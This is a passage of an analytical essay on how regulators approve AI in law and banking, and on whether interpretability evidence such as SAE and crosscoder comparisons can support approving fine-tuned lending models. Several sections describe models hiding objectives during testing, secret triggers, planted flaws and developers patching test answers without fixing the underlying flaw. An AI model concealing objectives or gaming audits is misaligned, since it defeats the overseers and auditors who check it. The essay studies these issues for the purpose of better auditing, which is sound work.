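Law has no general equivalent of a bank's model validation. Regulators license lawyers and law firms, who are responsible for the work they produce with AI. In the US, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies existing professional duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

Under the opinion, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do, but they don't need to be AI experts. How thoroughly they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. They also have to protect clients' information, supervise staff who use the tool and charge reasonable fees. A lawyer must get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that might learn from it and reveal it to others. A lawyer could meet the duty to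 understand a tool by testing it and reading the supplier's documentation, and the opinion doesn't require access to the model's weights.

Courts likewise focus on the documents that lawyers file. Some US judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output, but there is no uniform federal rule. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a certification rule but decided against it in 2024. Existing rules make lawyers responsible for false citations, regardless of how they produced them.

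In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. This is the closest thing to an official approval of a legal AI system, although the regulator did not certify the firm's model. It sought assurance that the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest.

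The regulator also considered the risk of invented legal authorities. Garfield's system does not propose case law, which removes one common source of such errors, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work, and the firm must carry insurance. These controls limit the harm a faulty model could do, but they do not establish what the model has learned and might not reveal a subtler problem, such as weaker letters for some clients than for others.

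Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence, such as an AI estimate of the losses from a fraud, when a party presents it without an expert. The party would have to show that the output would help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

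The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. On the normal timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. It would let each judge decide what shows that a method is reliable, and it does not mention activations or any other specific kind of technical evidence.

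## Whether feature evidence could support an approval

Regulators mostly let banks and law firms choose their own evidence, so a bank could use a comparison of features when it decides whether to approve a fine-tuned model. Whether it should depends on what it wants the comparison to establish, because justifying an extra test takes much less evidence than claiming that fine-tuning did no harm.

### Mechanisms or outcomes

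Tatsat and Shater, the Barclays analysts who studied Gemma's credit-risk latent, wrote their paper partly to show how interpretability methods could help banks meet regulators' requirements. In an online discussion of the paper, Shater said that validation is still very behavioural and that they want to move it towards the mechanisms inside models. They also acknowledge in the paper that researchers can't trace the workings of a very large model by hand, and that tools to automate this are at an early stage.

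Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as Acting Comptroller from May 2021 to February 2025, takes nearly the opposite view. He set it out in *AI Actionability Over Interpretability* (2025) and again in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*. When a conventional valuation model fails, risk managers can trace the fault to a component, such as a badly calibrated parameter, and fix it. Hsu argues that nobody can yet interpret generative AI in a way that lets a bank identify what to fix. The language model is also just one part of a system that may include document search, filters and other software. He wants regulators to tell banks that they don't need to "unpack the black box", as long as they can see enough to diagnose and correct errors.

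Hsu suggests breaking a task into fixed prompts. In a money-laundering investigation, one prompt might summarise a transaction, another check it against a list of warning signs, and a later one recommend whether to report it. If the recommendation is wrong, a reviewer can find the step that failed and rewrite its prompt. Hsu also recommends reading the model's written reasoning and logging what AI agents do, although he accepts that the reasoning may be unfaithful and the logs incomplete.

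This approach works best for errors that someone notices. A lender's assistant could give a plausible reason for every denial while treating some names worse than others, and no one could see the pattern from a single log. Hsu's premise is also too strong, because internal evidence can sometimes guide a fix. Chhabra and colleagues used a refusal direction to repair finance and law models.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read answers. There are too many possible prompts to test, and the auditor's choice of prompts can bias the results. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without removing the underlying flaw. The researchers want auditors to have access to weights and activations, permission to fine-tune the model, and information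 about its data and development. Interpretability is only one use of this access. An auditor with the weights could also search more efficiently for prompts that cause failures, or fine-tune the model to reveal dormant abilities.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because a system's answers show how it behaves in practice and this access carries fewer risks than deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. A bank could reasonably start every audit with the model's answers and seek deeper access only for claims it can't check that way.

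In recent statements, supervisors and the industry have not called for evidence from activations. The European Central Bank's supervisors reported in November 2025 that banks using AI for credit scoring were tracking its performance with various metrics, working on explainability and regularly assessing outside providers. In July 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for lighter regulation of low-risk AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need. The banking associations BPI and IIB have urged regulators to avoid restrictive rules that apply only to banks.

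### Directing further tests

Weak evidence about what a latent represents is enough to justify another test. If fine-tuning strengthened a latent labeled as playing down risk, a lender can ask its assistant about risky loans and read the answers. If the label is wrong, the lender loses some testing time, but it still bases its approval of the assistant on the answers, so the mistake needn't lead to a wrong decision.

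The main danger is that auditors neglect problems that don't show up in the latents. On some AuditBench models, giving the agent an internal tool made it less likely to find the hidden behaviour. A bank can limit this risk by running a standard set of tests first, then adding tests based on the latents. Feature evidence is already good enough to use this way if the bank has access to the weights.

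### Showing that a named change occurred

A bank may want to show that fine-tuning caused a particular change, such as weaker refusals of requests to hide losses. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose a format for similar claims. A developer would first state that its model reliably behaves in a certain way in a defined context. It would then support the claim with the usual refusal rates and three kinds of internal evidence:

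- a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a request should trigger the behaviour;
- an experiment showing that removing certain components reduces refusals;
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the components emerged during safety training.

A lender could adapt the comparison to check whether its own fine-tuning later weakened the same direction.

Seth and Sankarapu also suggest minimum results. The probe needs an AUC of at least 0.95, and removing the components has to change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. If the refusal rate normally has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, removing the components would have to lower it by at least 6 points. The difference before and after training only has to be above zero.

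That last requirement is too weak, because almost any further training will change the activations slightly. A lender could instead require a larger change than it finds in several harmlessly fine-tuned models. The probe's threshold also needs a comparison with simpler classifiers, since one based on word counts can come close to it. Seth and Sankarapu rely on agreement between the different kinds of evidence to guard against errors in any one of them. This protection is weaker if all the tests use the same prompts and so miss the same problems.

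An auditor with access to the original and fine-tuned models, causal tests and matched answers could make a good case that a specific change occurred, such as fine-tuning weakening refusals of particular requests. This evidence would not show that other safeguards survived.

### Explaining one decision to a customer

In *Managing explanations*, the Financial Stability Institute's paper on explainability, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) distinguish between explaining how a model works overall and explaining one output. Validators mainly need to know how the model works overall, while a customer who has been refused a loan needs an explanation of that decision. A crosscoder compares two models, so it is poorly suited to explaining why one applicant was refused.

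An auditor could use an SAE to measure which latents contributed to the decision, but the result would be hard to explain in a letter to the applicant. A 500-token application with 100 active latents per token produces 50,000 latent values. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once. They think a counterfactual suits a layperson better, such as telling an applicant that the bank would have approved the mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower.

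The lender can check that statement by changing the debt and running the model again. It should do this several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same application. Other changes might also reverse the decision, so one successful counterfactual doesn't prove that debt was the main reason.

Feature evidence could help check a doubtful explanation. If the letter gives debt as the reason but a latent for the applicant's neighbourhood had a large measured effect, the lender should change the neighbourhood and rerun the application.

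### Certifying that no harmful change occurred

Tests of answers can support a numerical bound on failures. Suppose a lender draws 300 prompts independently from the requests its assistant receives, and the assistant handles every one properly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 0.01$$

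The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 1%.

The bound doesn't cover other prompts, such as ones containing a secret trigger. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions also wouldn't count as 300 independent tests. The calculation assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the bound rises to about 2%. Even a 1% failure rate could be too high for a heavily used assistant, since it would mean 100 failures in 10,000 requests.

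Finding no harmful latent gives no comparable bound, because the latents in a dictionary are not a random sample of the ways fine-tuning could harm a model, whereas the test prompts are randomly sampled from the requests the lender cares about. A harmful change might have no latent, or an auditor might misread the latent that represents it.

To turn a clean result into a probability, the auditor would need to know how often the method finds flaws that exist. If π is the share of similar models with a serious flaw, s is the share of flaws the method detects and f is its false alarm rate on sound models, then

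$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that 10% of lending models have a serious flaw and that a feature audit raises false alarms on 10% of sound models. If the audit detects 80% of flaws, finding nothing lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 2.4%. If it detects 20%, the probability falls only to 9%.

Nobody knows the detection rate for naturally occurring flaws in finance or law models. Tests on planted flaws provide an estimate, but the samples so far are small. *Delta-Crosscoder* found a working latent in all ten of its model organisms. These are not a random sample of real flaws, because researchers chose the flaws and trained most of the models on narrow data that leaves unusually strong traces. Even if they were, ten successes would show only that the detection rate is above about 74%, at 95% confidence.

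Seth and Sankarapu point out that behavioural tests have a different weakness, since a model hiding an objective during testing can give the same answers as a model without one. They consider internal evidence necessary to rule out hidden objectives, but not yet mature enough to do so by itself. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for checking limits on bias and robustness. A lender can therefore certify a measured failure rate on defined requests, but neither kind of evidence currently lets it certify that fine-tuning caused no harm.

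### What a usable submission would contain

A lender's submission should identify both models and their exact versions, along with the fine-tuning data and any standing instructions. Otherwise, a reviewer might attribute a supplier's earlier changes to the lender's training. The lender also needs to describe the dictionary and its training text, since a dictionary trained only on loan files may lack a refusal latent.

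An audit should report reconstruction error separately for each model, on both financial and general text, because a large error for the tuned model may mean the features miss what fine-tuning added.

The auditor should also train the SAE several times and report how many of the runs produce each finding. SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, according to the title of a study cited in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

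The submission also needs detection rates, without which a reviewer can't interpret a clean result. The auditor could measure them by testing copies of the lender's model, some with planted flaws and some harmlessly fine-tuned, without knowing which are which. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) also recommends testing methods on random models or scrambled labels. It advises researchers to report negative cases, since hand-picked examples can make a method look more reliable than it is.

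The submission needs causal tests because many SAE features did poorly on them in earlier research that Roy and colleagues cite. It should report results for every latent it relies on, including those that had no effect. Lan and colleagues add a check for latents that are inactive when they should be active. For example, a fraud latent might fail to activate on Ponzi schemes because a more specific latent represents them. Ablating the fraud latent alone would then understate the model's use of the concept.

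Matched behaviour tests, which give the base and tuned models the same requests, are essential because customers experience the model's answers, and a latent can change without affecting them. A lender would include paired harmful and legitimate requests, and name swaps.

Finally, the lender should repeat the comparison after each update, since the old results may no longer apply. The consultancy iason notes in *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026) that generative AI systems can change continuously without formal redevelopment.

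### Practical obstacles

Many banks couldn't assemble this submission because they use suppliers' closed models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they relied on outside models. For outside models, Japanese guidance accepts validation based on the best available information, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

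A supplier could let an auditor run tests without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe systems for this kind of indirect access. Seth and Sankarapu propose secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed while an independent verifier repeats the developer's tests. They consider this feasible now for probes and smaller experiments on models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Comparing a model before and after training is harder because it requires access to the base model, which may be commercially sensitive. This is less of a problem for a bank that fine-tunes an open model, since anyone can download the base.

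Compute is another constraint. Seth and Sankarapu suggest limiting the verifier to roughly one day on an H100 chip, partly to stop it from searching indefinitely for a failure. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder experiments require far more compute than that. A verifier with this limit might have to reuse the developer's dictionary, and then it couldn't check whether the findings still hold when the dictionary is retrained.

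Few people have the expertise to review the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call on financial authorities to train their staff to assess explanations, and warn that even models designed to be interpretable can be hard to understand. A bank also needs an independent reviewer who can challenge the auditor's choice of dictionary, prompts and causal tests. Small banks might have to share these reviewers or hire them from outside.

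Reviewers also have no agreed thresholds for a pass. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A later study found that both were partly correct, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. A bank and its supplier could similarly defend different thresholds for a harmful latent. The bank and supplier should agree on thresholds before they see the results, and base them on tests of sound and flawed models.

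The developer often chooses and pays the auditor, who then has a financial reason to avoid a harsh verdict. Casper and colleagues cite independence as a general weakness of algorithm audits. In Seth and Sankarapu's proposal, an independent body can set minimum thresholds that the developer and verifier may tighten but not relax, and the verifier publishes the outcome even if it fails to reproduce the developer's results. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors or supplying the hidden test models itself.

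### Approving planned changes

A bank that fine-tunes a model repeatedly also has to decide which updates need a new approval. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that existing guidance leaves unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem for medical devices by letting manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their applications. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan.

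A lender could write a similar plan for its assistant. The plan might allow monthly fine-tuning on new loan files if the assistant passes the same behaviour tests each time. It could also require a full review if the refusal direction's separation of harmful from legitimate requests weakens by more than an agreed amount. Feature evidence could then trigger a review, but it wouldn't replace the behaviour tests. The plan wouldn't cover a new base model or a new use, such as deciding loans instead of answering questions about them.

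The comparison has limits. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas a bank would usually approve its own. Seth and Sankarapu also argue that medical-device regulation works partly because the ways devices fail are relatively well understood. Doctors can check a tumour detector against biopsies, but a lender can't list in advance every request its assistant will receive. The lender's plan would therefore need to include continued monitoring and a quick way to return to the previous version.
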